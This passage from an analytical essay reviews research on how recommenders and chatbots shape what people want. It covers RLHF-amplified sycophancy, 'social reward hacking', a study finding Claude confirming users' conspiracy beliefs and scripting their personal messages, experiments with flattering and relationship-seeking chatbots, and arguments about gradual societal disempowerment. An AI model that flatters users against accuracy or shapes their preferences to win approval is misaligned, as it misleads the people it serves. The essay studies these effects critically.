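These constraints allow a system to influence people within limits, while under ParetoUD it will often have to do nothing. But some of them can fail the way a satisfaction score does. Reflective endorsement relies on final preferences, so it would find no problem in the tenth week, when Nadia has no regrets. An inner coherence test would detect a problem while she still cared about her history course, but not if she dropped the course and lost interest in history too, because her preferences would then be coherent again.

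Bounded influence is more promising because it does not depend on her approval. Suppose the app moves her preferences 0.3 from the baseline in the first week and keeps them 0.6 away for the other nine. Kanwal and Tran add up these distances, so the total is 0.3 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.7, and a limit of 3 would rule out the change. The same limit would rule out an equally large change by an inspiring teacher, unless the baseline were another teacher. Kanwal and Tran also want to limit the speed of change, but their formula caps only the distance from the baseline at each step, so a sudden jump up to the cap would pass.

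Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure these distances, where to set the limits and which baseline to use. They also warn against using no intervention as the baseline when existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. A system that left a hungry wife convinced that her hunger didn't matter would stay within the limit on influence but wouldn't help her.

### Selecting what people see

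A feed can change what people want just by selecting what they see, because people rarely come to want things they never encounter. Suppose a new listener likes folk and jazz equally. A music app happens to offer her six folk songs and four jazz songs first, and she plays half of each, so the app records three folk plays and two jazz plays. If it divides the next ten songs in the same proportion, it will offer six and four again, and her behaviour will seem to confirm that she prefers folk. If it favours whichever style has more plays, jazz will gradually disappear from her recommendations.

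So far her taste has not changed, and only the app's record of it is wrong. After a year of hearing little jazz, she may come to prefer folk, and then the record will be right. Researchers call a prediction performative if it affects what it predicts. The survey *Performative Prediction* explains that a platform's predictions influence what people consume, which changes the data the platform learns from.

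Earlier researchers studied such loops mainly by simulation. *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* drew on evidence that seeing a predicted rating can bias the rating a person later gives, and simulated a system that keeps training on those biased ratings. VentureBeat's *Researchers find evidence of bias in recommender systems* reported another simulation, which used over a million film ratings. When a simulated user accepted a recommendation, the researchers added it to that user's profile. Over time, the recommendations moved away from what the users preferred, even when the algorithm just recommended the most popular films each user had not yet seen.

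Research has produced conflicting results on whether recommenders make people's consumption more or less varied. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) suggests that the conflict could reflect real trade-offs, differences between fields such as music and shopping, or just different ways of measuring variety. Its simulation combines users' existing preferences with the influence of recommendations and retrains the system on the resulting choices. Simulations like this can show what would happen if people responded in an assumed way, but not how often real people's tastes change.

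### Training on approval

Companies train chatbots partly on people's approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, this training rewards sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed how training can amplify a slight bias. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(β*r*), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and β is how strongly training favours high rewards.

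Suppose that before this training, the chatbot agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. Raters comparing an agreeing answer with a correct one choose the agreeing one 60% of the time, or odds of 3 to 2. If β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the chatbot agrees 27% of the time. If β is 5, the same rater bias multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the chatbot agrees 65% of the time. If raters had instead chosen the correct answer 60% of the time, training with β at 5 would have cut agreement to about 3%.

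Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models, which are trained to predict human approval, favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score. As the number of answers to choose from grew, picking the highest-scoring one produced more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the rest.

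Raters may prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief because agreement seems kind, or because they share the belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as when a user clicks a thumbs-up button. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. This requires detecting agreement reliably, which is hard when an answer only hints at agreement or leaves out evidence against the belief.

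Sycophancy raises an AI system's score mainly by appealing to preferences users already have, but it can also change those preferences. A user who always hears that her plan is good may become more attached to it or start to dislike advisers who disagree. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) calls it "social reward hacking" when an AI system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences in ways that bring higher ratings or longer conversations but harm the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without the user or the system intending it. For example, a companion chatbot might act hurt whenever a user says goodbye.

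### Dependence that people come to prefer

People may also come to want an AI system's help because they can no longer manage without it. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, call the end of this process preference inversion. A person has reached it only if she meets three conditions:

1. She prefers to go on delegating a task.
2. She can no longer do it unaided to a set standard.
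3. She discounts or denies what she has lost.

Someone delegates rationally, by contrast, if she wants help because the system is better at the task, and she either can still do it herself or has an accurate idea of what she has given up. Irene, who lets an assistant manage her money, delegates rationally if she can still draw up a workable budget, or if she can't but admits it and thinks the free time is worth more to her. If she can no longer draw one up but insists that nothing has changed, she fits the description of preference inversion.

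A researcher could ask Irene how well she would do without help, then have her draw up a budget alone. If she knows that budgeting is now beyond her and has decided that it was never worth doing, her preference is adaptive, like that of the fox with the grapes. If she wrongly thinks she could still do it, she depends on the assistant just as much, but her preference is not adaptive, because she doesn't believe the alternative is out of reach.

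Margondai and colleagues predict that people's unaided performance holds up until they have delegated a certain amount and then falls sharply, whereas the usual theory of skill decay predicts a gradual decline. Their prediction still needs to be tested by following individuals over time, because sharp falls at different times can look like a gradual decline when averaged across people.

A sceptic can reply that people have worried about new tools at least since Plato, whose Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues answer that AI systems can replace judgement, whereas writing replaced only memory and calculators only arithmetic. They add that many AI companies profit when people use their products for longer, and that an assistant may adapt to its user, which no calculator did. These are good reasons to expect AI to affect people differently from earlier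 tools, but they do not show that it has.

The three conditions are also a better test of whether Irene is deceiving herself than of whether she has power. Even if she knows exactly what she has given up, she still can't manage her money when the company doubles its prices. A young man who has had an assistant since childhood and never learned to budget can't be denying the loss of a skill he never had, so he does not meet the conditions. He resembles the people who worried Sen most, those who have never known anything better.

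### Narrowing, changing and widening what people want

We can't tell from Nadia's reports what happened to her options while her tastes changed. If the app dropped documentaries from its catalogue, or she lost the patience to sit through one, she can do less than before. But if documentaries are still easy to find and she could enjoy one whenever she felt like it, only her tastes have changed, and it is hard to see how she has lost any power.

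An app could also widen what Nadia can want. Suppose the clips explain enough about archaeology for her to follow lectures that would once have bored her, and she still enjoys documentaries. Her weekly score might rise from 0.7 to 0.95 here too. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to check what Nadia can still find, understand and enjoy, and judge which options matter, because an evening spent on lectures leaves less time for everything else.

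Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, worries about nudges, which influence people's choices while leaving every option formally open. For example, an employer nudges staff by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out. Koralus argues that if AI systems framed most of a person's choices in this way, her priorities would come less and less from herself, and she would live by "autocomplete for life". He acknowledges that nudges may be weaker than their supporters think, and cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias.

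He would rather have assistants that help people inquire, as Socrates did, and leave the judgement to them. If Irene were choosing between two jobs, such an assistant might ask what she would miss about her current job, whereas an autocomplete assistant would rank the offers and draft her acceptance. The questions could still steer her, as Socrates' questions often did, but she would have to work out an answer and could notice if it didn't satisfy her.

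### Whether satisfied preferences can justify a recommender

In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) criticise the usual defence of recommender systems, which is that these systems learn what people prefer and help them get it. They point out that this is an argument about welfare, because it assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer, and they call it "severely undertheorized and defective". In their view, research on recommenders has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted.

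The argument assumes that people's choices reveal their preferences and that satisfying those preferences makes them better off, but either assumption can be false. A pause on a video may not reveal a preference, and the hungry wife is worse off when she gets what she prefers.

A third difficulty arises when recommendations help create the preferences they satisfy. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that developers have new responsibilities when predictions steer the world towards particular outcomes. Nadia's satisfaction with clips can't by itself justify giving her a taste for them, because the same reasoning would justify giving her almost any taste the app could then satisfy.

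Khosrowi and Beck propose a research programme to give recommender systems a coherent theory of welfare, so a better account of preferences might still justify some of these systems. A company could appeal to what users would want if they were well informed and had thought about it, much as Baber does in defending utilitarianism. But clicks would then be poor evidence that the system was working, because people rarely think carefully before they click.

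Other writers would judge these systems by something other than preferences. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* recommends basing platform design on Sen's capabilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate them. A standard for video apps might require that users can always find full-length programmes and turn off autoplay. An inspector could check this without asking Nadia whether she is satisfied. But Nadia would help negotiate the standard, and after ten weeks of clips she might not think to ask for documentaries.

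## What studies of AI users show about approval and regret

Nadia and her scores are invented, but AI companies hold records of what real users ask for and approve of. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used the company's records to look for signs that conversations with its AI assistant, Claude, were disempowering people. Other researchers have run experiments that can show whether a chatbot changed what people wanted.

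### Looking for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered in this sense if they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values.

A transcript rarely shows what a user's values are or what she does after the conversation, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower her. They compare this to the potential a doctor has, because he controls both the prescription and much of what the patient understands about her illness. Whether he actually disempowers her depends on whether he acts in what she considers her interests.

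In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' suspicions that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" and told the user to leave. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded those with little relevance, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. The table gives the results as shares of all 1.5 million conversations.

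| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | About 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

These rates are low partly because so many people use Claude for technical work. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the figure was about 8%. Even a low rate can affect many people, since 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000.

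To check the ratings, the researchers compared Opus with human raters on 50 conversations. Opus gave each conversation seven ratings, including four for conditions that might make harm more likely, such as the user being in distress. It matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level of it 96% of the time. On a four-level scale, even random guesses would come within one level at least half the time, so the second figure is less impressive than the first may suggest. Fifty conversations are also too few to show how often Opus wrongly calls a conversation severe, which matters when fewer than one in a thousand may really be severe. Sharma and colleagues offer the results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

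### What users approved of

Claude's users can rate its responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations with such feedback from late 2024 to late 2025. The thumbs-up rate was higher than average among conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, and the same was true for value judgments and actions.

Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them gave more thumbs-up than average. But approval was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made value judgments that were not their own.

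This contrast partly results from the method. Opus often relied on a user's regret to identify actions that went against her values, as when one user wrote "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Someone who has just written that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Opus could identify a false belief from what the user did about it, whether or not she regretted anything. The low ratings therefore show little more than that people are unhappy when they realise they have made a mistake. The high ratings from people with false beliefs are more informative, because they show that someone can be misled and pleased at the same time.

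Users' approval of conversations that only had the potential to disempower them is harder to explain. A user who asks for help with a difficult email may click thumbs-up because she needed the email. Anthropic stresses that users usually asked for these answers, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings might reflect a lasting human desire to defer. They had no record of what users wanted beforehand, so the ratings do not show that Claude changed anyone's preferences. People who send feedback may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the raters would have rated a different answer.

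Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in user feedback over the year. People may have been relying on Claude more for personal decisions. Or Claude may have been making fewer basic mistakes, so users sent less feedback about those and personal conversations made up more of the rest.

If companies train on ratings like these, they may reward disempowering answers, just as training on approval can reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model (also called a reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering answers, had Claude generate 32 answers to each, and picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets. Picking from a larger set would have produced more disempowering answers if the preference model favoured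 them, and fewer if it penalised them.

The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. The preference model neither strongly favoured them, as the thumbs-up data might have led one to fear, nor reliably discouraged them. The prompts were not typical of real use, and the model that judged which answers were disempowering sometimes classified the same advice differently depending on whether it came with a phrase such as "but you know best".

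### What regret can't detect

In the 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had actually made a value judgment that was not her own. They warn against concluding that there were none, since their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised what had happened and said so in the same conversation. Someone who realises a month later that she judged her brother too harshly is unlikely to reopen the chat to say so. Opus did flag some cases in the feedback data, and the low ratings for value judgments come from these, but the researchers had no clear example to check its flags against.

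Suppose that 3,000 of the 1.5 million conversations, or 0.2%, left users with value judgments that were not their own, and that one in a thousand of those users noticed and said so. The researchers could expect to find three cases, with about a 5% chance of finding none. If only one in ten thousand said so, the chance of finding none would be about 74%. If nobody noticed, the researchers would find no cases, however common the problem was.

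People whose values have changed most are the least likely to feel regret. Someone who sends a cruel message that Claude drafted may be ashamed the next morning if they still think cruelty is wrong, but not if they have come to see it as just honesty. Similarly, most users who had adopted a false belief expressed no regret because they still believed it.

People can also regret actions that expressed their values. A woman who ends an unhappy relationship with a message Claude helped her write may wish the next day that she hadn't sent it, simply because she is lonely.

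Even a perfect record of inauthentic judgments would not measure how much influence people have. A prisoner who acts on his own values hardly counts as situationally disempowered, although he controls almost nothing. Conversely, a man who lets Claude decide who was right in a family quarrel may adopt a verdict that isn't his, but he can still ring his sister and settle the matter differently. Sharma and colleagues write that the gradual loss of human influence feared by Kulveit and colleagues could happen with or without much situational disempowerment.

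Their definition also leaves out some losses of ability. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS does not count as disempowered, because he can still see the world accurately and act on his values. That seems right while GPS works, but he now depends on its operator, much as Irene depends on the company that runs her assistant.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Researchers cannot tell from transcripts what a user would have thought without the conversation, but they can find out through an experiment that randomly assigns people to different chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with people who gave advice. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than the people did.

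They then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. They instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the agreeing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than those who had talked to the other version. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

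The experiment compared a chatbot that encouraged people with one that criticised them, so it cannot show how much each contributed to the difference. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval.

People's intentions about the conflict seem to have changed, but the researchers asked only right after the chat, so it is unclear how long the change lasted. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told participants only after the final survey that the chatbot had instructions to take a side. Many participants had described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

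In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the AI less, but its reply influenced them just as much. Colburn's test of covert influence would require checking whether people were still less willing to apologise once they knew that the AI had been told to agree with them, but the researchers did not test this.

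Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared people who used a chatbot with people who did not. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to share or how to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it.

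The chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. If flattery had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, their choices should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the choices to move further apart. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, people's choices moved together less, but they still did not end up significantly further apart than those of people with no chatbot.

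Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, while still learning from the information that comes with it. If so, these users were not deceived on average, even though the chatbot was biased. The experiment measured choices right after the conversation, so it does not show whether anyone's preferences changed in the long term.

This result shows that one cannot infer from a chatbot's flattery alone that it has made people more extreme. It does not refute the finding about conflicts, since someone deciding how to invest needs less reassurance than someone who has fallen out with a friend, and may find flattery easier to discount.

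The studies also seem to disagree about whether people like flattery, perhaps because people like being agreed with only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, but the ordinary one was already fairly flattering. Cheng and colleagues instead compared agreement with disapproval.

### Friends who are harder work

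Both of those studies measured reactions straight after a conversation, so they could not show what repeated flattery does. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Every other day, three groups discussed a personal topic with a chatbot, which agreed with one group, stayed neutral with another and challenged the third. A fourth group used no chatbot.

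Participants rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from close friends and family. They were still more inclined to ask people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one. The shift was small, but it appeared early and persisted for all three weeks.

People with the agreeing chatbot also became less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, although they spent no less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a chatbot that understands people effortlessly raises the standard by which they judge their friends. In their analysis, satisfaction fell because people came to feel almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives.

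Adaptation usually lowers people's standards, but here people seem to have become less content because they expected more. A company that asked only whether users liked the chatbot would have missed this, but a survey asking how satisfied they were with the rest of their lives could detect it. That survey might also miss the problem if people later stopped expecting their friends to understand them, because they would then be satisfied with their friends again while relying more on the chatbot.

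The participants rated how much their chatbot validated and challenged them, so they could tell how it behaved. But they may not have known that it was affecting how they saw their friends.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one tended to say that it gave the most objective advice. Some people may therefore prefer a flattering chatbot without mistaking it for a good adviser. Telling them about the flattery would do less to change their preference than to weaken the trust of someone who thinks the chatbot is impartial.

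### Liking a companion less and wanting it more

Approval and desire can also differ. Psychologists distinguish liking something (taking pleasure in it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it out). A smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year but still crave them as much as ever.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a study of 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to adjust how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and took an interest in the user, while at the other it was cold and formal.

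In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people became sadder about finishing each week's conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness at an ending.

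Kirk and colleagues also asked people before and after the four weeks how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. After adjusting for their earlier answers, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher out of 100 than those who had used the cold ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that a chatbot can change what people want. A separate group who had used a chatbot only once showed no such effect a month later, so the change seems to require repeated use. The experiment does not show how long the change lasts after people stop.

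23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The chatbot's manner explains only a small part of this. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person would show the pattern, which implies rates of roughly 25% with the relationship-seeking versions and 21% with the cold ones. Much of the 23% may therefore reflect daily use of any chatbot, or random variation in people's ratings. The estimate rose to one extra person in every 11 when people also discussed their emotions instead of politics.

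After four weeks, the relationship-seeking chatbot had made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health. People who discussed their emotions ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

Participants had consented to a study of AI conversations, and the researchers explained its aims at the end. The researchers did not test whether people still wanted AI companionship after learning that someone had adjusted the chatbot's warmth. There is also no sign that people wanted the chatbot because they believed human company was unavailable, so the change was a preference shift rather than an adaptive preference.

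A company that judged the chatbot by first impressions would overestimate how much people would enjoy it later. It would also be wrong to treat everyone who came back as satisfied, since some people return without much pleasure. Asking users repeatedly how much they enjoy the conversations would reveal these cases, because these people can still say that they like the conversations less.

People liked warmth, as they did flattery, only up to a point. They preferred moderately relationship-seeking versions of the AI to the warmest one, and became most attached to the moderate versions. Kirk and colleagues estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that moderate level.

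### Loneliness and the company people want

A lonely person feels she has less or worse company than she wants. She may become less lonely because she makes friends or because she stops wanting them. Trials of chatbots and loneliness have mostly measured how lonely people feel, not why that changes.

An early trial, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that people who talked to a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session. But loneliness also declined over the week in the control group. Feeling better after a conversation does not show that a person's social life has improved or that the benefit will last.

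In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting daily with another student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing short journal entries. Only those who texted another student became less lonely (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026), and the chatbot did no better than the journal. Loneliness among those who texted another student fell by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

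If Sam had taught students to want less company, their loneliness should have fallen even though they had made no friends. It did not fall more than among those who kept a journal, so the trial shows no sign of adaptation, at least within two weeks.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, they became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. These results are harder to interpret, because they could mean that people were adapting to having less company, that ChatGPT was a tolerable substitute for company, or that the season had changed. The study had no group without a chatbot to rule out a seasonal effect.

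After adjusting for participants' scores at the start of the study, Fang and colleagues found that those who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. Knowing that they were talking to ChatGPT would not have told them whether it was affecting how much they wanted to see other people.

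To find out whether people had adapted, a researcher could ask them before and after the trial how many evenings a week they would like to spend with friends if friends were always available, and then offer them an evening out. Someone who had found a substitute for company might still accept, while someone who had stopped wanting company would be more likely to decline, and might truthfully say they weren't lonely.

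## Whether a whole society could lose influence and stay content

The experiments with chatbots lasted a few weeks at most, so they can't show whether a whole society could lose influence over many years and not mind. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them. Sahoo argues that people might not recognise the loss, because AI would also shape what they want. Together, the arguments run as follows:

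1. AI systems take over much of the work that people do in the economy, culture and government.
2. People's influence over these institutions depends largely on that work, so their influence falls.
3. Their material lives stay good or get better.
4. AI systems make and select much of the culture that shapes what people want.
5. People formed by this culture do not want the influence they have lost.
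6. People demand redress only for losses they mind.
7. So people lose much of their influence and do not ask for it back.

The claim that people demand redress only for losses they mind is close to a truism. The other five premises are empirical, and most are forecasts. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17%.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could become disempowered, but their conclusion does not require anyone to be content. They say people might fail to stop the process because companies could use their growing wealth to influence both laws and public opinion.

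### Influence that comes from being needed

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have even more influence because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes has a reason to keep its people educated and productive. It also can't treat its soldiers and police too badly, because they might refuse orders. This kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has been without it.

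The closest historical comparison is rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments become more independent of citizens they don't need. Norway is a partial counterexample because it stayed democratic after finding oil, but it was already a democracy and kept taxing its citizens heavily.

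People can also lose work without losing influence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* compares two imaginary firms that install identical AI systems and halve the hours of work needed for each unit of output. One firm lays people off quickly and uses AI to monitor those who remain. The other shortens the working week, shares its profits and lets staff contest automated decisions. Kulveit and colleagues would expect competition to favour firms that leave people out. The strength of this pressure depends on the cost of keeping people involved, which may differ between industries.

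### Prosperity that hides a loss of influence

Kulveit and colleagues call it "relative disempowerment" when people remain well off but their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, so they would have many reasons to complain.

Kulveit and colleagues put household spending at about 70% of the US economy. Suppose an economy of 100 units grows tenfold while the households' share of spending falls from 70% to 20%. Household spending would nearly triple, from 70 units to 200, and statistics on growth and living standards would look excellent. But 80% of spending would now come from elsewhere, such as AI-run firms buying from one another, and a company that once had to please households could do well without them.

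A critic could reply that these households have gained power, because they can buy nearly three times as much. This is true of goods that AI makes plentiful, but less true of land and energy, because what a household can get depends on what others are willing to pay. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems could outcompete people for such resources. The relative loss would then become absolute, and people might not notice it until they had little power left to resist.

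Something similar could happen in government. Crime and corruption might fall and public services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them. Protest would achieve less against a state that could predict it and did not need the protesters' cooperation. Citizens might not notice a problem until they wanted something the state was not already going to do.

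In discussing culture, Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous peoples in North America as a comparison. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people, yet their cultures are marginal within modern states. This shows that a culture can flourish without much influence. But many Indigenous peoples have campaigned for land and self-government for generations, so the comparison doesn't show that members of such a culture fail to notice their lack of influence.

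### When wants move with the institutions

Kulveit and colleagues define a system as aligned to the degree that it satisfies human preferences, and they apply this definition to economies and states as well as AI. They grant in a footnote that culture shapes these preferences, and observe that many past cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible.

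These two footnotes are in tension. Suppose people want ten things from their institutions and get six of them, so the institutions are 60% aligned. A generation later, people get only four of the ten, but they have grown up in a culture that taught them to want just those four and one other thing. They now get four of the five things they want, so alignment has risen to 80%, even though they get less than before and may have lost all say over what they get.

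Kulveit and colleagues warn that institutions might drift away from providing what humans want. If people's wants drift in the same direction, anyone who measures alignment by what people currently want will find no gap between those wants and what institutions provide.

They reply that one can still study how different cultures affect human welfare. That is reasonable, but it requires a standard of welfare independent of the wants in question, and they do not supply one. They could use the wants people have today, and by that standard alignment would have fallen from 60% to 40%. But someone using the same method in 1700 would have counted the later demand for women's votes as a departure from what people wanted.

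Their argument is stronger if it relies on their definition of disempowerment, which concerns influence rather than wants. They would then have to explain why influence matters to people who don't want it. One answer is that people need influence to correct mistakes, including mistakes about what to want.

### The reflexivity problem

Sahoo calls a related difficulty the reflexivity problem. People judge their culture by standards they learned from it, so a change in the culture can also change the standards they would have used to object to it. In what Sahoo calls "memetic capture", AI systems displace people from making culture, from choosing what others see, and from the conversations in which people work out what they value, and people can then no longer recognise that this has happened. Sahoo concludes that elections, boycotts and public consultations are not enough to prevent it, because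 they all rely on people noticing a loss.

Under this definition, people who have been captured don't recognise what has happened, so none of them could report it. This invites Polsby's objection to talk of "real" interests, that no evidence could ever show the analyst to be wrong. Sahoo claims there is already evidence of AI's influence on culture, saying that recommendation algorithms have radicalised political debate and shifted elections. But the only support cited is a work from 2014, which is little evidence about the years since.

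Sahoo also draws too sharp a contrast between culture, where people supposedly don't notice what they lose, and the economy and politics, where they supposedly do. A worker notices when she loses her job, but a household would not notice that its share of total spending had fallen. And people often notice cultural change and complain about it.

The change in culture would produce contentment only if it changed people's views about who should decide things. AI systems could completely change a country's taste in music and films without making anyone willing to give up the vote.

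Sahoo's remedy includes giving citizens' assemblies, chosen by lot, binding powers over new kinds of AI before companies release them. The assemblies are supposed to act before AI has changed what their members want. But many members will already have spent years using recommender systems, so acting early would only reduce the problem.

### What economists could still measure

Welfare economics, the study of whether people are better off, has the same problem. It often relies on what people choose or would pay for, and avoids judging what makes a life good. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* considers a future in which AI can do most valuable cognitive work. It accepts that avoiding such judgments protects people's freedom to live differently, but argues that the method becomes unreliable when AI systems shape the preferences they observe.

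Suppose a town has an elected planning committee that costs each resident £10 a year, and residents would pay £30 each to keep it. The town then adopts an AI planning service, which tells residents for five years that the committee is slow and unnecessary. By the end, they would pay only £2 each to keep it. If two economists accurately measured residents' preferences, one at the start and one at the end, the first would recommend keeping the committee and the second would recommend abolishing it.

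The paper proposes that the more an AI system can influence preferences, the less weight purchases and engagement should carry as evidence of welfare. Evaluators should instead look for safeguards, such as whether people endorse their preferences on reflection and whether they can contest or reverse what the system does. Reflective endorsement is the weaker safeguard because AI could shape that too, whereas the town's rules determine whether residents can vote to bring back their committee, whatever they think of the committee.

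### Losing interest with or without persuasion

People could also stop wanting influence without any AI system teaching them to. In a hypothetical town, an AI system draws up the council's plans and nothing residents say at meetings ever changes them. Residents stop attending, and after a few years they no longer want to. This is the adaptation Elster described, and it would happen even if people made all the town's films, news and music.

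In a neighbouring town, the council still listens and changes its plans, but residents lose interest because their feeds make local politics look tedious. Their preference is not adaptive, because they know they could take part. They also still have influence if they choose to use it.

| | What residents believe | What might revive their interest |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to lost influence | Taking part would change nothing | Evidence that it now changes something |
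| Wants shaped by AI | They could take part if they wished | Different feeds, or friends who care about the council |
| Both | Taking part would change nothing and would be dull anyway | Possibly both of these together |

If adaptation alone is enough to make people content, the argument works without the premise that AI produces much of the culture. It still depends on people adapting to a loss of influence, and there is little evidence that they do. The panel studies found little adaptation to poverty and only partial adaptation to unemployment, and they did not examine influence.

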